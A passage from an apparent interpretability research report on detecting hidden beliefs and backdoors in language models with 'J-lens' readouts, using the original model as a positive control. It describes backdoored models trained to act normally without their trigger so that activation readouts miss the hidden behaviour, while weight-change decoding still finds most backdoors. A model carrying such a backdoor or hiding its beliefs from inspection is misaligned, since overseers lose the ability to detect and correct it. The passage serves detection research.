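A positive control makes an empty readout more informative. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model accept false statements in its prompt. Part of the training rewarded the model for not citing the tag that marks such a statement, so its written answers are weak evidence of what it believes. The researchers therefore counted words related to falsity in J-lens readouts. In the original model, which served as the positive control, a false statement raised the count well above its usual level. The readouts from the conditioned model gave no sign that it considered the statements false.

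The original model's result shows that the lens can detect disbelief in this setting. But the researchers fitted the lens on that model, so it could miss disbelief after further training if the training moved it to other directions.

In one case from the backdoor experiments, the content was probably missing from the activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some backdoored models to behave like the original on text without the trigger. The target words then ranked much lower in readouts of activations on ordinary text, and neither the J-lens nor the J++-lens ranked them highly. Decoding the weight changes with the J++-lens still found most of these backdoors, because the models had kept the hidden behaviour even though ordinary text hardly activated it.
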